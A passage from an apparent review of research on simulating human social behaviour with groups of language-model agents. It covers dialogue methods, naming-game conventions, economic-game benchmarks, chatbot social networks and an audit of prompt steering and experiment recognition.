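| The prompt only, and agents resent censorship | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 79.6 |
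| Both, and agents resent censorship | 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The policy can look excellent, useless or harmful depending on how the model reacts to one sentence in the prompt. The rumour still reaches 20 feeds, so none of these results measures the effect of showing it to fewer people. Even when the prompt and the recommender both stop the rumour, they do so for different reasons. A researcher who had tested only the prompt might conclude that a public warning is enough.

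If the real platform would announce its policy, the simulation needs both changes. In that case, the last row shows how a limit that works when users don't know about it could fail when they do. If the platform would apply the policy without telling users, the sentence gives the agents information that real users would not have.

The recommender version also has a weakness, because it assumes that readers who still see the rumour share it as often as before. In Baumann and Starnini's experiments, the model was more likely to share a post when more of its contacts had shared it. If the agents can see how many contacts have shared the rumour, dropping deliveries will also lower that number, and the policy will work better than estimated in the table. This is a good reason to run the agents instead of multiplying two fixed numbers.

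Li and Tao argue that many real policies work by changing exposure, incentives or constraints. A simulation made only of conversations may be able to represent such a policy only as an instruction in the prompt. It can then miss a real effect or produce one that doesn't exist.

### One writer or separate agents

Visibility also matters in a conversation between two people, because each has private thoughts. A researcher can ignore this by asking a single model, which knows both characters' goals, to write the whole dialogue. Zhou, Su and colleagues (*Is this the real life?*, 2024) compared this method with using a separate agent for each character. They used 90 situations, such as haggling over a chair or looking for a mutual friend at a party, and ran 450 simulations per model and method. GPT-4 then scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters had achieved their goals.

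| Method | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes both parts | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Separate agents that know each other's goals and secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Separate agents with private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |

The middle row shows that giving separate agents full information closed 89 percent of the gap for Mixtral but only 34 percent for GPT-3.5. So a single writer has some advantage besides knowing everything, perhaps that it can steer both characters towards the same ending.

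The single writer's success often looks like cheating. When two strangers were looking for a mutual friend, the single writer's characters first mentioned the right name 13 percent of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39 percent for separate agents. In the haggling task, the single writer's characters made a deal in 94 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for separate agents, because separate agents tended to leave when agreement seemed unlikely. Training separate GPT-3.5 agents on the single writer's dialogues raised the deal rate to 93 percent, but Zhou and colleagues think the agents had learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate.

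The experiment did not include people in the same situations, so it can't show whether 30 or 94 percent is closer to real haggling. Human judges found the single writer's dialogues more natural, partly because the separate agents talked too much. Researchers don't always report which method they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Generative Agents to learn that its first version wrote both sides of a conversation at once.

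Another 2024 study, *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024), did compare both methods with human data. It simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Across 40 simulations of five rounds each, separate GPT-4 agents behaved consistently with people 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single GPT-4. The separate agents also had an architecture adapted from Generative Agents, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies are compatible because people often fail to reach their goals, so a method that makes characters more successful can make them behave less like people.

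*Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same situations for a newer model, GPT-4o, and found the same trade-off. The single writer was still more fluent and better at reaching goals, but it leaked secrets. Separate agents improved when they first inferred what the partner believed, wanted, intended and felt, then drafted several replies and picked the best. They then did better than the single writer on some measures of dialogue quality. The agents also analysed video of each other's faces, so the improvement doesn't come from the inference alone.

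In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 part of a real meeting or debate and had each model write the next 30 turns for all the participants. The models produced far fewer misunderstandings, interruptions and similar disruptions than the real participants had. When the prompt asked for these at a natural rate, the models produced too many. The study didn't test simulations with a separate agent for each participant, so the shortage of disruptions may come from the models themselves as much as from having one model write every part. Still, writing every part may make misunderstandings less likely, because the model has access to what each speaker means when it writes the others' replies.

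Separate agents are the better default for simulating people with conflicting interests. A single writer may be good enough when nobody has anything to hide or when the researcher only needs plausible dialogue.

### One agent in two environments

If the environment is separate from the agents, a researcher can move the same agent from one environment to another. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for doing this. Its agents can send messages only through the environment. They can also use tools, such as a news search, to get information without moving the clock forward. If looking up eviction law is a tool call, Ruth can do it and still pledge on the same day, whereas treating it as an action would use up her turn.

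Kuroki and colleagues placed agents running on GPT-4o-mini in OASIS or in a simulated economy, then tested them for cognitive biases without clearing their memories. Agents from OASIS showed more favouritism towards their own group and a stronger preference for immediate rewards than agents with no past. Agents from the economy were more inclined to value things highly because they already owned them, but were less averse to losses. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that social media had rewarded quick reactions and group loyalty, while trading had made the agents used to losing. They ran the experiment three times but didn't test these explanations. The memories also differed in topic and wording, which could change a model's answers even if the agents had learned nothing from their experience.

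In another experiment, agents alternated between a stock market and a social network where people were discussing Amazon's new physical shops. Some agents started posting about Amazon's share price. In the market, they placed 6.1 percent more orders to buy a technology stock and 8.5 percent fewer to sell it than agents without the social network. Yet the stock's price rose more slowly than it did without the social network. The agents' enthusiasm did not predict the price, which also depended on how the market matched their orders.

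Both experiments raise a problem for anyone who reuses agents, because the agents remember earlier simulations. If Ruth has already lived through one simulated strike, her memory of it may affect how she acts in the next, so a researcher who compares two landlords has to reset her memory between simulations.

### Are realistic agents enough?

Li and Tao's main claim is that even agents that behave exactly like people would produce misleading results in an environment that shows them the wrong things or lets them act at the wrong times. They contrast this with the view, which they attribute to Anthis and colleagues' 2025 position paper, that the main obstacle is making individual agents realistic. On that view, sufficiently humanlike agents would produce realistic groups without much modelling of the environment.

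The Music Lab is strong evidence for Li and Tao on this point, although they don't use it. Its participants were real people, and their downloads were spread more unequally across songs when the website listed songs by popularity. A simulation that modeled the listeners perfectly would therefore still have got the inequality wrong if it used the wrong page layout.

The environment isn't always the main bottleneck. The excessive copying in Hashemi and colleagues' simulated music market, for example, depended largely on the choice of model. The ultimatum game has a few well-known rules, so the remaining errors are mostly in how the players are simulated. A social network whose recommender is a trade secret is the opposite case, because even perfectly simulated users would need to be shown the posts real users would see.

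Other researchers worry that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of older agent-based models. If the rules determine the result, the agents only add narrative detail. In the rumour example, each share puts the rumour in ten feeds, so it dies out whenever readers share it with a probability below 0.1. The result is the same whether agents share at 0.02 or 0.09, however different their personas and reasons are.

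Li and Tao accept that this can happen, but reply that leaving out explicit rules moves the assumptions into prompts, turn-taking and software defaults, where they are harder to find. A researcher can check for the narration problem by replacing the agents with random choices that have the same average rates. If the rumour spreads in the same way, the language model has contributed nothing to that result, though it may still matter for other results, such as what people say about the rumour.

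Chen and colleagues want agents and environments to keep changing each other, and they regard unpredictability as a feature. Real institutions do change in response to what people do. A successful rent strike, for example, might lead to a new tenancy law. But if the environment's rules change during a run, the researcher can no longer change one rule and hold the others fixed, which is how Li and Tao propose to find out what causes a result. She could let the tenants vote on new rules, have the program record each change, and then rerun the strike from the day before a vote with the old rule kept in place.

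## Do groups of interacting agents behave like groups of people?

A convention is a rule that a group follows without having voted on it. If most tenants in a building keep left on the stairs, a new tenant has good reason to do the same, although keeping right would have worked just as well. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions form. In this game, players try to pick the same name as each player they meet. No leader chooses the name, and no player can see the whole group.

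Groups of people in laboratories settle on a single name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether groups of language models do too.

### How the game works

In the standard version, 24 agents run on the same model. At each step, the program picks two of them at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes both players' choices and the scores from its last five encounters. The prompt describes a two-player game, with no mention of a larger group. The program shuffles the list of letters for each player in every encounter, so that agents can't agree simply by taking the first one.

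Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all now old. With every model, the group ended up using one letter. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains how agreement can start from nothing. Let x be the probability that an agent says "cat" rather than "dog". When the agent hears a word, it moves some way towards it:

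new x = (1 − α)x + αy,

where y is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and α is how strongly the agent adapts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and α is 0.2. If the first speaker happens to say "cat", the listener moves to 0.6 and becomes more likely to say "cat" to the next agent. An arbitrary choice has become evidence for somebody else. If speakers could pass on their probability of 0.5 instead of a word, every listener would stay at 0.5 and no convention would form.

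Chance can decide which word wins in a small group, but chance choices tend to cancel out as the group grows, so that even a slight bias in the model determines the winner. When Tanaka had groups of GPT-4o agents choose between the two words, the winner varied among groups of 8, but "cat" won consistently in groups of 800. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern in the follow-up to the original naming-game study. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A researcher who runs only small groups may therefore conclude that a convention is arbitrary when a larger group would always have chosen the same one.

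### A bias that single agents don't show

Flint Ashery and colleagues also reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference for either letter in its first choice, but groups of each model favoured one of them. The table shows how this happened with Llama 3.1.

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it says M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
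| Said Q, heard M | 95% |
| Said M, heard Q | 0.5% |
| Said Q, heard M; then said M, heard Q | 55% |
| Said M, heard Q; then said Q, heard M | 85% |

After one mismatch, the agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter. The last two rows describe an agent that has switched and then failed to match again. The rows differ only in that the letters are swapped, so an unbiased agent would return to its original letter equally often in both. Llama 3.1 returned to M 85 percent of the time but to Q only 45 percent. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, its third choice was M in 56 percent of cases. Each additional choice of M exposes another agent to M, so M's advantage grows.

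This is strong evidence that researchers need to study interaction. Someone who surveyed the agents individually would find no preference and would wrongly expect the groups to choose each letter equally often. In the follow-up, groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the models' first choices were nearly identical. A researcher can detect such a bias with the follow-up's table of answers to every possible history, but would build one only if she already suspected that the history mattered.

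However, Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat the agents as stand-ins for human participants. They suspect that this kind of collective bias may be specific to language models and call for tests with people. If so, the bias is a reason to study groups of agents, but also a reason not to use them as models of human groups.

### Overturning a convention

People sometimes change a convention because a committed minority refuses to follow it. In a 2018 experiment with human groups, a minority succeeded once it reached about a quarter of the group. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated this with agents that had already agreed on one of the two letters, adding agents that always said the other.

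Large enough minorities took over, as they had among people, but the required size ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, a majority, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began on the weaker letter abandoned it even without any committed agents. The models therefore reproduced the existence of a tipping point but not where it occurs among people. A campaigner would learn very little from this range about how many tenants it takes to change a habit in Ruth's building.

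### Do the models know the experiment?

The naming game is decades old, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just be repeating what they learned from that data. They gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a match, and how the game will end. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted the final agreement.

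Barrie and Törnberg also object that the code builds in part of the result. They say that after a match, the program narrows an agent's options to the matched word, which makes further matches on that word more likely. Disguising the letters would not solve the larger problem, because a model can still recognise the structure of the game. A completely new game might solve it, but researchers would then need to show that the game captures some human behaviour worth studying.

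In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the update rule is a standard part of the naming game and acts only on pairs. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one person or a population, and every model answered "one" every time. The models advised sticking with the first successful letter in such a game. If the agents followed that advice, different pairs would get stuck on different letters, so knowing how two players coordinate is not enough to explain how 24 do.

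A simple example supports this part of the reply. Suppose there are two letters, and every agent keeps its letter after a match and adopts its partner's after a mismatch. When an agent using Q meets one using M, they swap letters. The number of agents using each letter never changes, so the group never agrees. To reach agreement, agents must depart from this rule, for example through the uneven choices that the table shows after two mismatches.

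The reply is also convincing about which letter wins. There is no textbook prediction that Llama agents should prefer M to Q, and a memorised ending would not explain why a committed minority can overturn an existing agreement. But the models may have learned how to respond to a match or a mismatch from descriptions of coordination games. The convention could then emerge from interaction, as Flint Ashery and colleagues claim, even if the individual choices behind it came from the scientific literature. Such a simulation would be weak evidence about why people form conventions.

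Barrie and Törnberg point out that people can have the same problem. In one earlier study, economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts. Researchers can learn more about both people and models from games in which the familiar answer is wrong.

### Five experiments with human benchmarks

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces SILICA, a set of five simulated environments: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a group of bargaining games, a number-guessing game and the naming game. Each can be compared with a published human result. Twelve open-weight models completed 9,115 runs.

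For most numerical results, a model counts as matching people only if the 90 percent confidence interval for its difference from the human average lies entirely within a margin fixed in advance. The test for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses a human range instead, and the test for the naming game is whether a convention usually forms.

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribution in round 1 | 50% of the player's points | 8 of 11 |
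| Public goods: contribution in round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation | 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game: offer | 40% of the total | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game: gift | 28% of the total | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game | A convention forms | 10 of 12 |

In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pool. A player who contributes one point therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each finishes the round with 32 points instead of 20, but any one of them would finish with more by contributing nothing while the other three contributed everything.

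People typically begin by contributing about half, then give less as the game goes on. Eight of the eleven models began close to the human average, but seven of the eleven ended up contributing more than they had at first, and three didn't change. Only Qwen3-32B declined, starting at 15 percent, far below the human average, and falling to nothing.

Even the match in the first round is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because half is an obvious amount to contribute and some models chose it with almost no variation. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents contributed 50 percent in the first round of every run, which matched the human average but not the differences between people.

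A much simpler program better reproduced how people's contributions change over time. Bin Tareaf gave the same game to agents that followed a fixed "conditional cooperator" rule, contributing more when others did. Their contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent, much as in human groups. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple program that learns from its payoffs cooperated in 42 percent of rounds, which is within the human range, while every language model fell outside it. For these two games, a classical agent-based model would have been a better choice for a researcher studying how cooperation develops.

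### An institution that backfires

SILICA also tested punishment as an institution. In one version of the public goods game, players can give up one point to take three points from another player. In human experiments, this option tends to raise contributions because players punish free riders. Among the agents, it lowered last-round contributions for four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percentage points.

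In the median model, at least one agent paid to punish in 97 percent of runs. Models that spent more on punishment tended to show larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand that they can punish, but that their groups respond in the opposite way to human groups. A correlation across eleven models can't establish exactly why, but the comparison between games with and without punishment is experimental. If the owner of Ruth's building tested a system of fines on such agents, the simulation could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

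### When the familiar answer is wrong

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of familiar games to separate memory from calculation. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation always gives a higher payoff than defection, including in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known pattern in the ordinary game, because the other player can no longer retaliate. In this version it only lowered the model's payoff, so Barrie and Törnberg's explanation fits well.

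The ultimatum game gave a similar result. Normally, a player who rejects an offer gets nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a player received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so every offer below 40 was worth refusing. Bin Tareaf gave each model the same offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points. Qwen3-32B now rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cut-off matched people's usual behavior rather than the new payoffs.

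Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, placed the cut-off correctly, and it was also the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Some others had no consistent cut-off. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Memorisation therefore explains only some of the failures, because other models' choices seem to have followed neither the human result nor the payoffs.

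Agents' behaviour sometimes depended on how information was presented, which should not matter. Bin Tareaf found that presenting the same information differently changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content or design, such as a selfish persona or a different group size, did so in 56 of 111. It is reassuring that few presentation changes had a significant effect, but the effects could be very large. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

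### The names in a different order

In SILICA's naming game, agents running on at least five of the twelve models agreed from the start, which weakens what first looked like confirmation that conventions come from memory. Six models reached agreement after 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the software could detect it. Bin Tareaf had detailed records for five of these six, and in each of the five, all of the first twenty pairs matched on the first name in the list. By chance, only one pair in ten would have matched.

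But all the agents had seen the ten names in the same order. In a further test with eight models, Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order. The five models that had agreed at once now took 75 to 129 encounters, and Gemma 2 took 250 instead of 130. They still settled on the same names as before. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times as long and reached agreement in only two of three runs.

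The list was therefore part of the reason the agents had agreed instantly, and without it they had to negotiate. They also preferred the same names, which helped them agree 2 to 28 times faster than simple agents with no such preference. Bin Tareaf concludes that the process is related to the human one but does not match it.

This result is less decisive for the dispute over the original study than it may seem. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list, so its order can't explain their conventions. They had also left the letter A out of their main set of ten. Agents that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly picked A, even with no memory, and every group settled on it. SILICA's names included A. A preference for A is an individual bias that a single question can reveal. SILICA did not test the more surprising claim that groups can develop a bias absent from their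 members' first choices.

SILICA repeated the test with committed minorities. Bin Tareaf could estimate the tipping point for seven models, and none of the estimates fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent. Two models tipped at 20 percent, just below that range, and five needed at least 30 percent. In two other models, even a minority of 40 percent failed to tip the group. The tipping points vary less than in the original study, but they still depend on which model the researcher chooses.

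### What SILICA leaves open

All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so others can easily repeat the experiments, but the results don't show how the most capable models of late 2026 would behave. The comparison of reasoning with other training uses only one reasoning-trained model, which completed only part of the programme.

A larger model can resemble people in one game but not in another. In SILICA's number game, each of two players requests between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount. A player whose request is exactly one below the other's gets a bonus of 20, so players benefit from thinking one step further than their opponent. Within the Qwen3 family, the distance from the human choices fell from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.06 for the largest. Yet the largest model was also the one whose contributions in the public goods game fell to zero.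 Better reasoning may help a model anticipate an opponent and also lead it to stop contributing to a pool when contributing loses it money.

The human benchmarks also have limits. They come mainly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, some rest on a single experiment, and most are averages. These limits make the successes less convincing, but they explain little of the failures in the later rounds, because contributions that rise to nearly 100 percent are more than slightly different from human behaviour.

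### Do agents follow others too readily?

Games with points are a narrow part of social life. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents change their political beliefs after learning what others think. They used data from 341 people in an earlier experiment on immigration or on oil and fuel. Each participant rated a statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), saw some other people's ratings, could change their own, and then chose whom to follow in the next round.

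Proma and colleagues gave 12 open models the participants' demographic details and personality scores. The models then went through the same three stages and saw the ratings the real participants had seen. This is a replay, so it can't show what would happen if a network of such agents influenced one another.

In 10 of the 12 models, the distribution of first ratings already differed significantly from the human one. The best correlation between a model's ratings and those of the people it imitated was only 0.31. Models without extended reasoning tended to agree with the statements too much, while models with it tended to agree too little.

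Proma and colleagues measured social influence by correlating the difference between the neighbours' average and a person's first rating with the person's later change in rating. If Ruth starts at 1, her neighbours average 3 and she changes her answer to 2, she has moved towards them. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and averaged 0.47 among models without extended reasoning. The exception was Qwen3 4B, at roughly zero.

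Proma and colleagues conclude that the models conform more than people do. This agrees with the simulated music market, where agents copied one another too much. But part of the difference could come from the measure, because the first rating appears in both of the quantities being correlated. Suppose a model picks both ratings at random and ignores its neighbours, whose average is always 2. After a first rating of 0 it can only stay or move up, and after a 4 it can only stay or move down, so it appears to move towards its neighbours. The correlation would be about 0.7. The models remembered their first ratings, so their answers were probably less random than this, but Proma and colleagues set a high temperature of 1.2 to make the answers more varied. Repeating the second question without showing the neighbours' ratings would show how much of the movement is noise.

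In the last stage, the people the models followed had similar average ratings to those the participants followed. Some of this agreement was inevitable, since both chose from the same few people. But the models chose people whose views were further from their own, so they showed less homophily (the tendency to form ties with similar people) than the participants did.

### A society of chatbots

He, Wallis and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about homophily in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (*British Journal of Psychology*, 2024). They studied the first 28 days of Chirper.ai, a social network whose users were all chatbots. Human visitors wrote each character's background, and a language model, usually GPT-3.5, then determined what the character posted and whom it followed. The data cover 33,299 chatbots and about 313,000 interactions between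 pairs.

After two weeks, clear communities had formed around languages such as English, Chinese and Japanese. Among the English-speaking chatbots, posts within a community were also more alike than posts across the population as a whole. Nobody had instructed the chatbots to seek out similar characters. He et al. see this as evidence that a language model can infer a social habit from a character description.

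The platform's design may partly explain the chatbots' apparent preference for similar characters. Each chatbot's feed combined posts from accounts it already followed with results from its own keyword searches. A character that searches in Japanese will mostly find posts in Japanese, and one created as a cook will probably search for food. Separating a preference for similar characters from the effect of search would have required showing some chatbots only random posts.

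The pattern was also weak among the English-speaking chatbots. Pairs that interacted more posted more similar content, but the correlation never exceeded 0.024 in size, so the frequency of interaction accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in similarity. The study shows that chatbots can form recognisable communities, but it analysed no human network for comparison, so it does not show that these communities resemble human ones in strength or origin. James He, a co-author, co-founded a company that sells simulations of this kind.

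Neighbours can be similar because similar agents find each other or because agents become more similar after they meet. The Chirper study doesn't separate these causes, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to know whether moving Ruth to another building would change her views.

### Moltbook

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines influence among agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with posts, comments, votes and topical forums. The paper puts Moltbook's registered population at about 2.6 million. It defines socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any change that would have happened anyway.

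Li and colleagues converted posts into lists of numbers, as Generative Agents did with memories, and averaged the lists for each day. After an early burst of activity, the averages became almost identical from one day to the next. But individual posts still varied widely, and agents kept introducing new phrases and dropping old ones, so the community did not collapse into a few repeated topics.

A stable average is weak evidence that the agents had developed a common culture. Agents published tens of thousands of posts a day at the peak, and an average over so many posts would change little even if no agent ever read another's. Results that follow individual agents over time are more informative. Li and colleagues found what they call "interaction without influence". Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and what an agent wrote seemed to depend on its model or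 its initial prompt. No lasting leaders emerged, and agents often made up the influential figures they referred to.

This seems to contradict the naming game, where 24 agents respond to their partners so strongly that they soon all use the same letter. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. In the naming game, the prompt mostly describes what other players did, agents can answer only with a letter, and matching earns points. On Moltbook, an agent has its own instructions, can write about anything and gains little by agreeing. The two studies also measure different things. An agent might adopt a neighbour's opinion on one question without visibly changing the overall meaning of its posts. So there may be no general answer to whether language models conform too much or too little, because a researcher can get either result by changing what the agents see and what they gain by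 agreeing.

### What uncontrolled communities can show

Moltbook and Chirper show that large numbers of agents can keep a social network busy for weeks, and that neither size nor constant contact is enough to make them influence one another. These findings about agents matter in their own right, because companies and individuals now use agents that encounter other agents. A small experiment with fixed roles might never reveal how such agents behave when nobody has given them a common task.

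It is much harder to learn about people from these platforms. On Chirper, people wrote the characters, and on Moltbook, whoever sets up an agent can tell it what to post. *MoltNet* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites work on separating human influence from behaviour that emerges among the agents. If a thousand agents start discussing the same idea, it could be because they persuaded one another, because they share a model, or because their owners all read the same news story. Only the first would be a social process among the agents.

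Each platform also has only one history, whereas the Music Lab had eight. Nobody can tell from a single run of Moltbook whether its lack of leaders is typical or whether a few different posts in the first week would have produced leaders. And an observer cannot remove one feature, such as voting, to see what changes.

A researcher with her own copy of such a platform could test directly whether agents influence each other. She could show some agents the replies their neighbours wrote to them and show others replies on the same topics from a separate copy of the community. If both sets of agents behave alike, their particular neighbours have no influence on them. She would have to run the same test with human users to find out whether people behave the same way.

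## How much of the group behaviour comes from the prompt or the training data?

Suppose 20 of the 24 households in a simulated building join a rent strike. That count alone doesn't show why they joined. The tenants may have persuaded one another. But if every persona includes the sentence "you side with your neighbours", the model may just have followed that instruction. It may also have reproduced a pattern from its training data, which contains many accounts of rent strikes but few of strikes that never happened.

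A 2026 workshop paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, calls this problem observational equivalence. A simulation can produce the same distribution of outcomes through different combinations of recall from training, compliance with the prompt and interaction between agents. Even predictions as accurate as those Hewitt and colleagues got from GPT-4 don't reveal which combination produced them. On this view, researchers can use simulations for hypotheses and forecasts, but they can treat a simulation as evidence about people only after stating and testing the assumptions that connect it to the social process.

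A researcher can try to separate the three sources by changing one thing at a time.

| Where the strike comes from | The tenants can't communicate | The sentence about neighbours is gone | The same choice in an unfamiliar setting, with no rent or strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenants' influence on one another | Fewer strikers | No change | No change |
| The prompt | No change | Fewer strikers | No change |
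| The training data | No change | No change | Fewer strikers |

In practice the sources act together. A tenant told to side with her neighbours has to find out what they are doing, so either of the first two changes would reduce the number of strikers. Bin Tareaf's altered games, in which the familiar answer was wrong, were a change of the last kind. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes that researchers base their claims on the effects of interventions like these and check that the effects hold with other models and wordings.

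### An audit of 576 studies

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* shows how rarely published simulations rule out other explanations for group behaviour. The auditors searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and used language models to screen 2,575 records. They then judged the 576 studies in the resulting 350 papers on the six criteria that give PIMMUR its name.

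| Criterion | A study passes if | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Its agents have at least one kind of personal description, such as age, values or a role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | One agent's output affects what another sees or does | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents act repeatedly and keep some record | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Fewer than three of six language models find steering in the prompts | 46.7% |
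| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six language models can identify the experiment from its instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | Its authors compare the results with data on people | 36.1% |

These percentages exclude studies that reported too little to be judged. Of the 576 studies, 91.1 percent clearly failed at least one criterion, and only 14 passed all six.

Haase and colleagues want researchers to add memory and interaction, but most of these studies already have both. The studies usually fail because of their prompts, the model's familiarity with the experiment or the lack of a human comparison. Turning a set of single questions into an agent simulation therefore does not solve the most common problems.

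The contrast is partly a result of the audit's design. The audit included only studies with interacting agents, so a high pass rate on interaction was almost certain, and any stored record was enough to pass on memory. The realism criterion is also lenient in one respect, because a study passes if it compares its results with human data, whatever the comparison shows.

The criteria of using human data and passing on unawareness seem hard to meet together. Among studies of bargaining games, 56 percent used human data but none passed on unawareness, while among studies of open-ended agent societies, 88 percent passed on unawareness but none used human data. Both groups are small, with 16 and 10 studies, but the pattern makes sense because experiments often run on people provide a good benchmark and appear often in the models' training data. The trade-off is not inevitable, since all the studies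 of crowd movement that the auditors could judge passed on unawareness, and 60 percent of them used human data.

### Language models as judges

Verdicts on minimal control depend heavily on which model is judging. Each of the six models received a study's prompts and stated aim, then judged whether anything in the prompts could steer agents towards the expected behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra approved 28 percent of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 73 percent.

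The auditors compared the models with human judges on 33 simulations. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa that averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often objected to personality traits in a persona, while the human judges considered these a legitimate way to make agents differ. Only 13 percent of studies of hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, passed on minimal control, but the rules of these games require the researcher to tell some players to deceive the others.

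The auditors call their pass rates upper bounds because researchers who don't publish their prompts probably have more to hide than those who do. But overly strict judges would make the rates too low, and nobody knows which of these two errors is larger.

To test unawareness, the auditors gave each model a study's instructions, told it to forget them, and asked it to infer the user's intention and name the social phenomenon under study. The models succeeded in 65.2 percent of cases. This shows that models can often work out a study's purpose when asked, but not that the agents did so during the simulation or that it changed their behaviour. The auditors also used models from 2026, while many of the studies used older models that may have recognised less.

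In an earlier review of 39 papers with older models, the recognition rate was 50.8 percent. The auditors conclude that more capable models are less suitable for repeating known experiments. This is plausible, but the two rates come from different sets of studies, so the models may not account for all of the increase.

### Five experiments run again

Changing the experiments gives stronger evidence than asking about them. The auditors repeated five published simulations, first with the original prompts and then with a revised design. They chose studies that had released their code, had failed on minimal control or unawareness, and had claimed to resemble human behaviour. Because of this selection, the results can't show what share of all published findings would hold under a revised design.

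| Experiment | Main change | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believe the news at the end | 32.8% |
| Social balance | Agents infer relationships from conversation instead of reading labels | 60.7% of groups are balanced | 34.4% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to be accurate | The message changes slowly | It changes faster |
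| Herd effect | Agents talk with their peers instead of reading a list of answers | Agents often switch to the peers' answer | They switch less often |
| Network growth | Agents choose friends by impressions instead of friend counts | A few agents have very many friends | The same |

In a simulation of fake news, two of 30 GPT-3.5 agents started out believing a false story, and the group discussed it for 20 rounds. The original prompt told agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should "demonstrate a similar tendency". In their reasoning, agents repeated this instruction and then endorsed the story. Without the instruction, many wanted independent verification first, and when the story was about science, all the agents disbelieved it within five rounds in nearly every run.

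The average difference was 23 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). The auditors also reworded the rest of the prompt to check whether any change in wording would have the same effect. A gap of 16 points remained, so the instruction itself seems to matter. However, about a third of the agents believed the news even without the instruction. Removing the instruction also made another source of error more visible. Agents who rejected the news often relied on the model's knowledge, of geography for example, which many real readers would not have.

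**Social balance.** The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people avoid unbalanced patterns of friendship. For example, if Ruth likes both Dennis and the landlord, who dislike each other, she should eventually side with one of them. In the version the auditors used, a group of three is balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends have a common enemy.

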